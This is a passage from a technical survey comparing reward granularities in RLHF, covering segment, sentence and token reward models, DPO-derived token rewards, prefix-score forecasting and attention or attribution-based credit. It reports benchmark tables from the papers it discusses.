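To test whether finer rewards lead to better policies, researchers train several reward models on the same preference pairs, one that scores whole responses and others that score smaller units. They then optimise a copy of the same starting policy on each reward model and compare the results. These experiments compare complete training procedures, which often differ in more than the size of the unit.

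### Segments between the token and the whole response

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue that a single token is too small to score. It may be a word fragment such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on later tokens that a left-to-right reward model has not yet processed. They instead score segments, short runs of tokens that ideally form a complete phrase.

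To find the segments, they run the supervised fine-tuned model over each response and measure how uncertain it is about the next token. With z for a possible next token, this uncertainty is the entropy

H(sₜ) = −Σ_z π_SFT(z | sₜ) log π_SFT(z | sₜ).

Token yₜ starts a new segment if the entropy H(sₜ) exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.75 in the main experiments. Entropy is usually low within a phrase, where the next token is easy to predict, and higher at the start of a new phrase, where many continuations are possible. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves the response whole, so the same code also trains the token and whole-response baselines. Another baseline, labelled "sentence", splits the text at punctuation, including commas and colons, so its units are often only clauses.

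Yin and colleagues score a response by averaging its segment rewards, and they train the reward model on these averages with the Bradley–Terry loss. They decided to use the average after inspecting their data, where chosen responses seemed to contain more phrases that answered the prompt. They trained on about 700,000 open preference pairs and then ran PPO on separate prompts.

The table shows the results for Phi3-mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion parameters. The last two rows show hybrids that use a reward model at a granularity it was not trained for.

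| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Whole-response model, applied to segments | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 |
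| Segment model, applied to whole responses | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 | 30.9 |

Rewarding smaller units did not consistently help. Sentence rewards had a higher raw win rate than whole-response rewards, but their responses were 21% longer, and their length-controlled win rate was lower. Token rewards were less than a point ahead of whole-response rewards on length-controlled win rate and four points behind on Arena-Hard, and only segment rewards led on both.

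Two other starting models gave the same ranking on the length-controlled measure:

| Starting model | Before PPO (%) | Whole response (%) | Token (%) | Segment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 14.93 | 19.39 | 22.48 | 26.19 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 16.31 | 21.20 | 23.84 | 25.11 |

On Llama 3, segment rewards beat token rewards by only 1.3 points, which could be chance, since each method has a single score on 805 prompts. The evidence for segment rewards is stronger on Arena-Hard, where the two Llama policies wrote responses of almost equal length (616 and 622 tokens) and the segment policy scored 30.4% to the token policy's 26.0%.

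Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25, which produced segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average, worked much better than a cutoff of 1.5, which produced shorter segments. Segment training did not damage other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the segment policy scored 86.7% and the token policy 87.3%, compared with 81.6% for Phi3-mini before training and 77.8% after whole-response training.

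### Reusing a reward model at another granularity

When the whole-response reward model scored individual segments, the policy performed worse than before training and its responses were less than half as long. The reward model's training had not constrained its outputs at earlier positions, and each output scores all the text so far. If the outputs after each of three segments are 1, 2 and 3, they sum to 6, although the finished response scores 3. If unfinished text tends to get negative scores, each extra segment lowers the total, which would explain the short responses.

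The opposite hybrid averaged the segment rewards and gave PPO the average at the end of the response. It reached 27.15%, almost the same as the ordinary whole-response model, so the segment model was no more useful for scoring whole responses. It did better only when PPO received its rewards during the response.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, avoid counting the opening repeatedly by taking differences. The reward of sentence cᵢ is the change in score that it causes:

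r̂(cᵢ) = r(x, c₁, …, cᵢ) − r(x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

The response score is a weighted sum of these differences. A small attention mechanism sets the weights, giving more weight to a sentence when the text up to that point resembles the full response. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank labelled pairs correctly, this model scored 80.7%, compared with 78.0% for a whole-response model and 76.4% for a token model trained on the same data.

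The gain for policies was less clear. When another language model judged the responses, a policy trained on sentence rewards beat one trained on whole-response rewards 58.5% of the time, but only 51.4% after length control. With 805 prompts, 51.4% is indistinguishable from a tie, so most of the raw advantage probably came from length. The sentence-reward policy beat the token-reward policy 53.4% of the time before length control and 62.8% after.

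Qiu and colleagues also derived sentence rewards from a whole-response model, using the change in its score after each sentence. Their own policy beat the one trained on these rewards 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after length control. They attribute this to errors in scoring incomplete text. However, if all the changes have equal weight, they add up to r(x, y) − r(x), where r(x) is the score of the prompt alone. Errors in the intermediate scores cancel out, so they don't change which policy is best. They can only make that policy harder to learn, for example by adding noise to the credit for each sentence.

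Averaging the differences worked about as badly. The average is (r(x, y) − r(x)) / n for a response of n sentences, which amounts to dividing a whole-response score by length. The policy trained this way won 24.8% of comparisons with the policy from the full method.

### Trained on averages, optimised on sums

Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average of the segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. As with token rewards, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the difference between two averages unchanged, so preference data cannot determine c. Its value depends on the network's initial weights and how training proceeds. But c adds cK to the sum for a response of K segments, so it affects how much each extra segment increases the reward that PPO maximises. In the table, response A has 10 segments with an average reward of 0.5, and response B has 14 with an average of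 0.4.

| Constant added | Average of A | Average of B | Sum of A | Sum of B | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 9.8 | B |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | B |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | A |

The reward model scores A above B by the same margin in every row, but PPO favors the longer response B unless the constant is below −0.15. In a model trained on sums, by contrast, the constant at least reflects how length relates to preference in the data.

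A normalisation step before PPO removes the constant. Yin and colleagues give segment k of K the location p = k / K. On a sample of the preference data, they fit the mean and standard deviation of segment rewards as functions of location:

Mean(p) = w log p + b, Std(p) = v log p + d.

Each reward then becomes (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p). If all rewards rise by c, so does b, and the two changes cancel. A segment now earns a positive reward only if it is better than is typical for its location. They compared this with three simpler choices on Phi3-mini:

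| Normalisation | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 2,446 |
| Mean and standard deviation of all segments | 17.34 | 2,420 |
| Mean and standard deviation of last segments | 20.30 | 2,551 |
| Location-aware | 31.05 | 2,257 |

With any of the simpler choices, segment rewards did worse than whole-response rewards, which reached 27.05%, so the success of segment rewards on this model depended on the normalisation. The long responses and low win rate without normalisation are consistent with the mismatch. But the arbitrary constant cannot be the only problem, because subtracting the mean of all segments also removes the constant, and that version had the lowest win rate.

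Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of responses. Openings such as greetings tend to receive low rewards, so subtracting one overall mean makes their rewards strongly negative and discourages the policy from writing them. Using one overall mean instead of a location-aware one mainly changes how the reward is distributed within a response, and hardly changes the total. Over a long response, log p averages about −1, so the location-aware version subtracts about b − w per segment, which is close to the overall mean. If the standard deviation varies little with location, the two versions give a response nearly the same total reward, up to scale. The large difference between the trained policies must then come from how PPO learns from rewards at different positions, or from the changing standard deviation.

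PPO also needs a rule for placing a segment's reward on its tokens. The main method divides it evenly among them. Yin and colleagues tried two alternatives:

| Placement of a segment's reward | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided evenly | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Undivided, with zeros on the other tokens | 25.98 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
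| Repeated in full on every token | 26.34 | 1,795 | 23.0 |

Repeating a segment's reward on every token changes the objective, because a 20-token segment counts 20 times. The other two rules give any one response the same total reward, yet the policies trained with them differed by 18% in response length. Yin and colleagues found that long responses during training typically contained a few very negative segments, which should discourage long responses. They suggest that zeros on the other tokens dilute this signal and that repetition exaggerates it. The undivided reward scored best on Arena-Hard, but it also produced the longest responses, and the scores were not corrected for length.

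### DPO's token rewards inside PPO

Zhong and colleagues obtain token rewards without training a separate token reward model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a policy with DPO and then gives its implicit rewards to PPO. The reward on each token is

rₜ = β₁ log( π_DPO(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ) − β₂ log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ),

and the last token also receives the score of an ordinary whole-response reward model. The experiments set β₁ to 0.05 and β₂ to 0.01. Without the whole-response score, the best policy would be proportional to π_ref × (π_DPO / π_ref)⁵, which strongly exaggerates the changes that DPO made. Zhong and colleagues add the score to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short.

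Their theoretical argument for token rewards also limits how many attempts a learner needs. It uses the log-probability of each token under a strong model as the reward, so the best response is the most probable one. If that response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), where A is the vocabulary size, they calculate that a learner needs at most A^(ξ+1) attempts when it abandons every opening whose probability is below this threshold. A learner that receives only a total score for each response of H tokens may need A^H attempts.

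Their count omits a factor of up to H, because improbable openings can branch off at every position. The saving is still enormous, but the bound is far too large to be a practical number of samples. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the best response has a probability of one in a billion, A^(ξ+1) is 5 × 10¹³.

A second theorem bounds the error when token rewards are learned from preference pairs. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs if the pairs cover the kind of text the best policy would generate. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward.

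In the experiments, every method started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The Arena-Hard scores in this table adjust for length and formatting.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |
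| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, token rewards moved to sentence ends | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total adjusted to equal the whole-response score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The last three rows are more informative than the comparison with PPO. Moving the rewards to the last token leaves each response's total and the best policy unchanged, but it lowered the win rate by six points. In the final row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of DPO's rewards from the last token's reward, so DPO affected only how the total was distributed across tokens. The policy still did about as well as with full RTO. DPO's rewards apparently helped by making the objective easier to learn, as good reward shaping should, rather than by improving the judgement of whole responses.

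RTO's lead over ordinary PPO may have other causes, because RTO used reward and value models with 1 billion parameters where PPO used 8 billion, and the two policies had different learning rates. RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summary to PPO's in 67% of 100 comparisons, but PPO was a weak baseline there, since it won only 41% against the model it started from.

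### Token weights inside DPO

Token rewards can also guide DPO directly. In *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each token has its own value of β, so the response score becomes

Σₜ β f(r̂ₜ) log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ),

where r̂ₜ is an existing token reward and f is a function with positive values. In practice, r̂ₜ is DPO's implicit reward. The derivation replaces the original objective with a separate problem for each token, in which the policy maximises that token's reward minus the KL penalty and ignores later tokens. This is reasonable if the reward is an optimal advantage, which already includes the later consequences, but not for token rewards in general. Zhu and colleagues report improvements over the best competing method of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. They also found that the policy was still good once the loss had converged, which they describe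 as uncommon for methods of this kind.

The attention-weighted version of DPO by Huang and colleagues needs no token rewards. It uses the starting model as a judge, which compares the two responses and outputs a one-token verdict. Each response token's weight reflects how strongly the last layer attends from the verdict to that token, averaged over both orders of presenting the responses. The first token of a response attracted up to 12.6% of the attention, usually without being important, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average. Words such as "True", "No" and "False" had some of the highest weights.

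These weights depend on the pair, so the same response would have different weights if it were compared with another response. That fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has one score. The method raised AlpacaEval win rates by 12 points for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and by 27 for the public chat version, but its lead over SimPO was at most 4 points. Neither TGDPO nor attention weighting isolates the effect of granularity, because both also change the loss.

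### Dense rewards at equal computing cost

The policy comparisons so far mostly use the same prompts and the same number of passes through them for each method. A denser reward may need more computation per update, and that extra computation could instead be used for more updates with a simpler reward.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured the token use of dense rewards in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. The study made 1,668 training runs on six models, including runs that tested how to select prompts. The baseline was GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same credit. The main dense reward, a Monte Carlo reward, cuts each solution at five points and samples four continuations from each cut. The fraction that reaches the correct answer estimates the value of the partial solution, and each segment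 receives the change in this value as credit. If one of four continuations succeeds from the start of a segment and three of four succeed from its end, the segment receives 0.5.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the Monte Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points in accuracy after the same number of updates, but its continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the Monte Carlo reward. The learned critic generates no extra text because it predicts the value of a partial solution from the policy's internal state. The table gives the difference in accuracy from GRPO, in percentage points.

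| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Monte Carlo, two continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, one continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for each change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, final reward minus predicted value | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The Monte Carlo deficits are smaller at equal training time because generating text in large batches takes less time per token than training on it. The critics do worse on that measure because fitting them adds 23 to 24% to training time. In experiments with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues also gave four dense-reward variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use its token budget. All four had lower average accuracy than GRPO, by 1.1 to 5.2 points, although one of the two smallest differences could be due to chance.

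In a separate training recipe with a higher learning rate, the Monte Carlo reward had no clear advantage even after the same number of updates. With a large weight it lost 12.4 points, although the part of its update that varied within solutions still closely matched an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. A reward can therefore do harm when it is weighted too heavily, even if its updates are in the right direction.

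These results apply only partly to rewards learned from preferences. Most of the compute for the Monte Carlo reward goes to sampling continuations during policy training. A segment or token reward model doesn't need those samples because it can score every position of a finished response in one pass, and most of its extra compute goes to training it beforehand. The learned critics are more comparable to such a model, and they stayed within about a point of GRPO.

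The outcome signal also differs, since GRPO received a direct check of each answer, while training on preferences relies on a learned score that may be wrong. The matched-compute tests used models of up to 4 billion parameters and did not include a separately trained implicit reward model like the one in RTO. Singh and colleagues tested the log-ratio of the current policy to its reference model, and the update it produced had almost no alignment with the estimated direction of improvement. But that log-ratio had not been trained as a reward, so the result is weak evidence about DPO's token rewards.

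In their experiments, doubling GRPO's learning rate raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B by 1.9 points, and confirming gains of one or two points took dozens of paired runs. Yin and colleagues reported a 1.3-point lead for segment rewards over token rewards on Llama 3, which is a difference of this size and rests on one score for each method.

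## Tests of whether token scores locate good and bad text

Token rewards can improve training even when they mark the wrong tokens, because spreading a response's total reward over its tokens can make the best policy easier to learn without changing which policy is best. Improvement from training is therefore weak evidence that the high-scoring tokens are what make a response good. Researchers test this more directly by comparing token scores with the location of a known fault, such as the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. A weaker test is whether the score of half a response predicts which of two responses people preferred.

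### Ordinary reward models on unfinished responses

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a final-token reward model trained on full responses with the Bradley–Terry objective can give any score to an unfinished response. In their example, a reward model gives zero after every token except the last and still fits the preferences perfectly.

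Trained reward models do only a little better than this result suggests. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven of them on the first half of both responses in held-out pairs. They ranked between 48% and 60% of the pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found 57% agreement with the label after five tokens and 60% after 50 on Anthropic's dialogue data. In *TreeBoN* (2024), scores fluctuated so much from sentence to sentence that a response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one.

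Two studies report much closer agreement between partial and final scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the score of the full response. But a correlation across many prompts can be high just because some prompts get high scores whatever the response, so it doesn't show that partial scores can rank two responses to the same prompt. Some responses in *InCo-DPO* also had fewer than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical.

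An unfinished response can also be judged on its text so far, instead of by the label of the full response. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to choose the better of two openings. These choices matched the label of the full responses less than 45% of the time at five tokens and less than 65% of the time at 50 tokens. Ordinary reward models agreed with the two judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so some of the reward models' apparent errors may be reasonable judgements of the text so far.

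### Training every prefix to predict the final score

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), gives the intermediate scores a definite meaning. Write rₜ for the score after t tokens and r_T for the final score. The method aims for

rₜ = E[ r_T | x, y₁, …, yₜ ],

which is the average final score over the ways in which responses in the training data continue from that prefix. To achieve this, it adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss for each response:

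- **Lookahead consistency:** Σ_{t<T} (rₜ − sg[r_T])²
- **Smoothness:** Σ_{t<T} (rₜ − sg[rₜ₊₁])²

The stop-gradient sg holds its contents constant, so training moves the earlier score towards the later one and not the reverse. The main experiments weight the lookahead term at 0.01 and the smoothness term at 0.1. Neither term needs new labels or extra layers.

A small example explains why the first term leads to an average. Suppose that three quarters of the responses with a certain opening finish with a score of 4, and the rest finish with 0. If the opening's score is f, the expected squared error is

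¾(4 − f)² + ¼f² = 3 + (f − 3)².

The best choice is f = 3, the mean final score. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of the final score plus the squared distance between f and the mean, and training can reduce only the second part.

The smoothness term trains the score just before the last token to match the mean of the final score. It trains the score before that to match the mean of this mean, which is again the mean final score, and so on back to the first token. Without the stop-gradient, training would minimise all the squared differences jointly. The best score at each position would then be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the scores would change too slowly in response to new text.

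The lookahead and smoothness terms match the standard ways to train a value model for PPO. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, a prefix's value is the expected final reward. The lookahead term fits each prediction to the final reward, as Monte Carlo learning does, while the smoothness term fits each prediction to the next one, as temporal-difference learning does. But the target in TCRM is the reward model's own final score rather than a human judgement, so any error in that score also affects the scores before it.

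As with Qiu and colleagues' sentence rewards, each token's reward is the change it causes in the score:

dₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁, with r₀ = 0.

If the scores after each of four tokens are 1.0, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the token rewards are 1.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.4, which add up to the final score of 0.6. When the scores are exact conditional expectations, each reward after the first averages zero over the possible next tokens in the training data and is an advantage under the policy that generated those data.

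### Accuracy on half a response

Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of Skywork, a set of 80,000 preference pairs, and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly. The implicit model scores text by DPO's log-ratio, and TC-λ is an earlier method that also encourages consistent scores over time.

| Starting model | Ordinary, half | Implicit, half | TC-λ, half | TCRM, half | Ordinary, full | Implicit, full | TCRM, full |
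|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 | 93.5 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
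| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 92.5 |

TCRM greatly improves accuracy on half-responses with almost no change on full ones. Implicit rewards do better on half-responses from the two smallest models and from Qwen3 8B, but they barely improve with size and are always worse on full responses. TCRM's large jump between 8B and 14B may not come from size alone, because Nikulkov also halved the batch size there.

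At the weights used in the main experiments, each term alone raised half-response accuracy on Llama, the lookahead term to 77.9% and the smoothness term to 61.1%. Too much weight damages the reward model. With a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy on full responses fell to 72.8%.

Accuracy on half-responses also depends on the data. In a separate comparison, the Llama model trained on Skywork correctly ranked 84.6% of half-response pairs from Skywork, but 71.1% from UltraFeedback and 58.0% from Anthropic's dialogues. Its accuracy on full responses fell similarly, from 92.1% on Skywork to 75.4% on UltraFeedback and 62.6% on Anthropic's dialogues.

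These results show that TCRM can predict the label early, which is easier than locating the text responsible for it. If chosen and rejected responses in a dataset tend to differ in style, the first half of each may be enough to predict the label, even when the text that decided it comes later.

### What a prefix score measures

A conditional expectation, like the prefix labels that Gao and colleagues used, depends on who writes the rest of the response. An opening with a small error can have a high expected score if the writer usually corrects such errors. Nikulkov therefore describes the score as a forecast of the outcome, not a measure of the prefix's own quality. The same is true of an alternative from Rashid and colleagues, which gives every prefix the label of its full response. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores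 gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred response.

The policy that writes the continuations keeps changing during reinforcement learning, but this did little harm in Nikulkov's PPO experiment, where a frozen TCRM served as both the reward model and the value model. Using one model for both roles cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model stayed similar. A version with a small trainable addition to the value model produced responses about as good as ordinary PPO's. A judge model preferred its responses in 33.7% of 1,000 comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%.

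TCRM's prefix scores also only approximate the expected final score. If they were exact, the difference between the final score and a prefix score would be uncorrelated with the prefix score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so responses with high-scoring openings tended to finish even higher than predicted. The prediction error fell as responses continued but did not reach zero, because the end-of-sequence token often changed the score sharply. Before that token, the response could still add a correct or false statement, so part of the reward is credited to the decision to stop.

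In another early result, scores started too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even exact expectations would show this pattern. Grouping the responses by label uses information that the opening does not contain.

In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 in place of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers after it, while an ordinary reward model's scores were noisy throughout. In another, the prompt asked for the capital of Italy. The score for "It is Rome" fell over the first two words and regained much of the loss at "Rome". The opening words were not false, but they ruled out the concise answer "Rome", which had the highest final score.

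### Finding wrong steps in mathematics

ProcessBench tests location more directly, using mathematics solutions with the first wrong step marked and solutions with no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of solution, so a model can't do well by flagging an error in every solution or in none. For this test, Nikulkov trained a separate TCRM on mathematics solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct, the same data that Yuan and colleagues used for their implicit process reward model.

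| Model | Labels used in training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | Steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | Steps | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 8B | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Implicit, Llama 8B | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
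| Implicit without a reference model, Llama 8B | Final answers | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| TCRM, Llama 8B | Preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

TCRM narrowly has the best average among the models trained without step labels. Nikulkov chose the rule and threshold for calling a step wrong separately for each Llama model in the table, by maximising F1 on the GSM8K problems, which also count towards the average. On the other three sets, TCRM averages 36.9, compared with 37.8 for the implicit model without a reference model.

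The gap to the models trained on step labels is much larger, and size doesn't explain most of it, since the 7B model reaches 73.5. But step labels don't guarantee a high score, as two other 8B models trained on them averaged below 29.

The last row distinguishes forecasting a response's quality from locating its errors. TCRM on Llama reached 84.7% accuracy on half-responses after training on preference pairs, but it was poor at finding wrong mathematical steps after training on the same kind of data. The switch to mathematics probably explains part of this failure, but high accuracy on half-responses does not carry over to finding errors in other kinds of text.

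Labels on whole responses can teach a network something about individual positions. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a critic that gives every token a value and is trained with the whole response's reward as the target for each one. Its values carried information about which tokens were wrong and responded to changes in single tokens. Wrong tokens are easier to learn than correct ones because a single token can be enough to make an answer fail but not to make it succeed. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) reports mixed results in mathematics, where token values scored some errors correctly but were too noisy to pinpoint others.

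### Attention weights as token credit

Other methods extract token rewards from a reward model without training it again. The method of Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the final score in proportion to attention. In the reward model's last layer, attention weights determine how much information the final position takes from each earlier token. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. If αₜ is the weight of token t, its reward is

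r̂ₜ = αₜ r(x, y).

They can also blend this with the ordinary reward at the last token, which leaves the total unchanged.

They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to hold a dialogue. The table gives the average reward during PPO training. The uniform method gives every token an equal share of the final score.

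| Task | Final score only | Uniform | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, uniform rewards produced about 86% of the improvement, although they contain no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues required film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, training on the final score alone often collapsed, while training with uniform or attention rewards remained stable. A judge model preferred the attention-trained dialogue policy to the ordinary one 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the uniform policy. The film review results are the best evidence that the attention weights themselves helped.

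Attention weights are never negative, so a false statement in a response with a positive score still receives positive credit, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In Nikulkov's ProcessBench results for the mathematics TCRM, changes in the model's prefix scores gave an average F1 of 44.9, while attention credit from the same network gave 24.7.

Attention credit also changes what PPO learns from each token, even though the rewards add up to the same total. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from its own position onwards. A late token affects the whole final score, but part of that score has already gone to earlier tokens, so the late token gets credit for only part of its effect.

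### Changes in an ordinary reward model's score

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards each token with the difference between successive prefix scores, as TCRM does, but takes the scores from an unmodified reward model. These rewards leave the best policy unchanged, as do the sentence rewards that Qiu and colleagues derived from a whole-response model. Each reward also depends only on the text up to its token, which avoids the problem with late tokens.

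The experiments compared PPO with and without these rewards on general questions from the Nectar dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned model before PPO. The table shows each policy's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Task | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama 7B | +2.0 | +39.0 |
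| Questions | Llama 3 8B | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries | Llama 7B | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The trained reward model's score rose in all six cases, but GPT-4's evaluations clearly improved in only three. On a third task, Li and colleagues used two reward models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. RED usually improved both scores, but with one REINFORCE-style method the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

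Attention credit did badly in Li and colleagues' question-answering test. With Llama 3, the policy trained with it won 28% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model and lost 52.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that attention failed to capture how tokens affected the score. The method's earlier success may therefore depend on the task or the training settings.

RED takes its rewards from the kind of prefix scores that predict preferences only slightly better than chance, so its gains must come from something other than accurately locating good and bad text. Li and colleagues added random noise to every token reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. Even when the noise varied as much as the original rewards, the policy scored higher than one trained on the final score alone. They present this as robustness to poor redistribution, but it also means that better training results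 cannot show that the rewards mark the right tokens.

### Reward shapes found by Bayesian optimisation

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, estimate each token's contribution to a response's score using LIME and SHAP. Both methods score many copies of the response with different tokens masked, then fit a linear model whose coefficients estimate how much each token's presence changes the score. Koo and colleagues convert the coefficients into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiply the final score by each share. A token that lowered the score therefore still gets a small part of it, with the same sign as the total.

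They then combine the shares from LIME, SHAP and attention with the ordinary final reward. They choose the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to pick the next weights to try. In each of the 25 trials, they briefly train a policy on 80 samples and measure its average reward on validation prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the fine-tuned starting model, for policies trained on prompts from two datasets.

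| Reward | Anthropic helpfulness data (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| Optimised SHAP and LIME | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| Optimised SHAP, LIME and attention | 51.0 | 59.6 |

Combining SHAP and LIME worked well on both datasets, but adding attention lowered both win rates. A perfect search could have avoided this by setting attention's weight to zero, so 25 trials were probably too few. On MT-Bench, SHAP without optimisation scored highest, at 7.81, compared with 7.61 for the optimised pair and 7.17 for the final score alone.

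The search favours a high average score on validation prompts, without testing whether each token deserved its share of the reward. Koo and colleagues note that these explanation methods often fail to highlight the words people consider relevant. In the examples they examined, most reward shapes still gave considerable weight to the final token.

### Attribution within a reasoning step

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, so each reasoning step already has its own score. They define a token's influence as the fall in that score when a neutral "null" token replaces it. Testing every replacement would require one pass through the network per token. They instead use a linear approximation,

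Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e_null),

where eᵢ is the vector that represents token i in the network, e_null represents the null token and ∇R is the gradient of the step's score with respect to eᵢ. One forward and one backward pass give the influence of every token.

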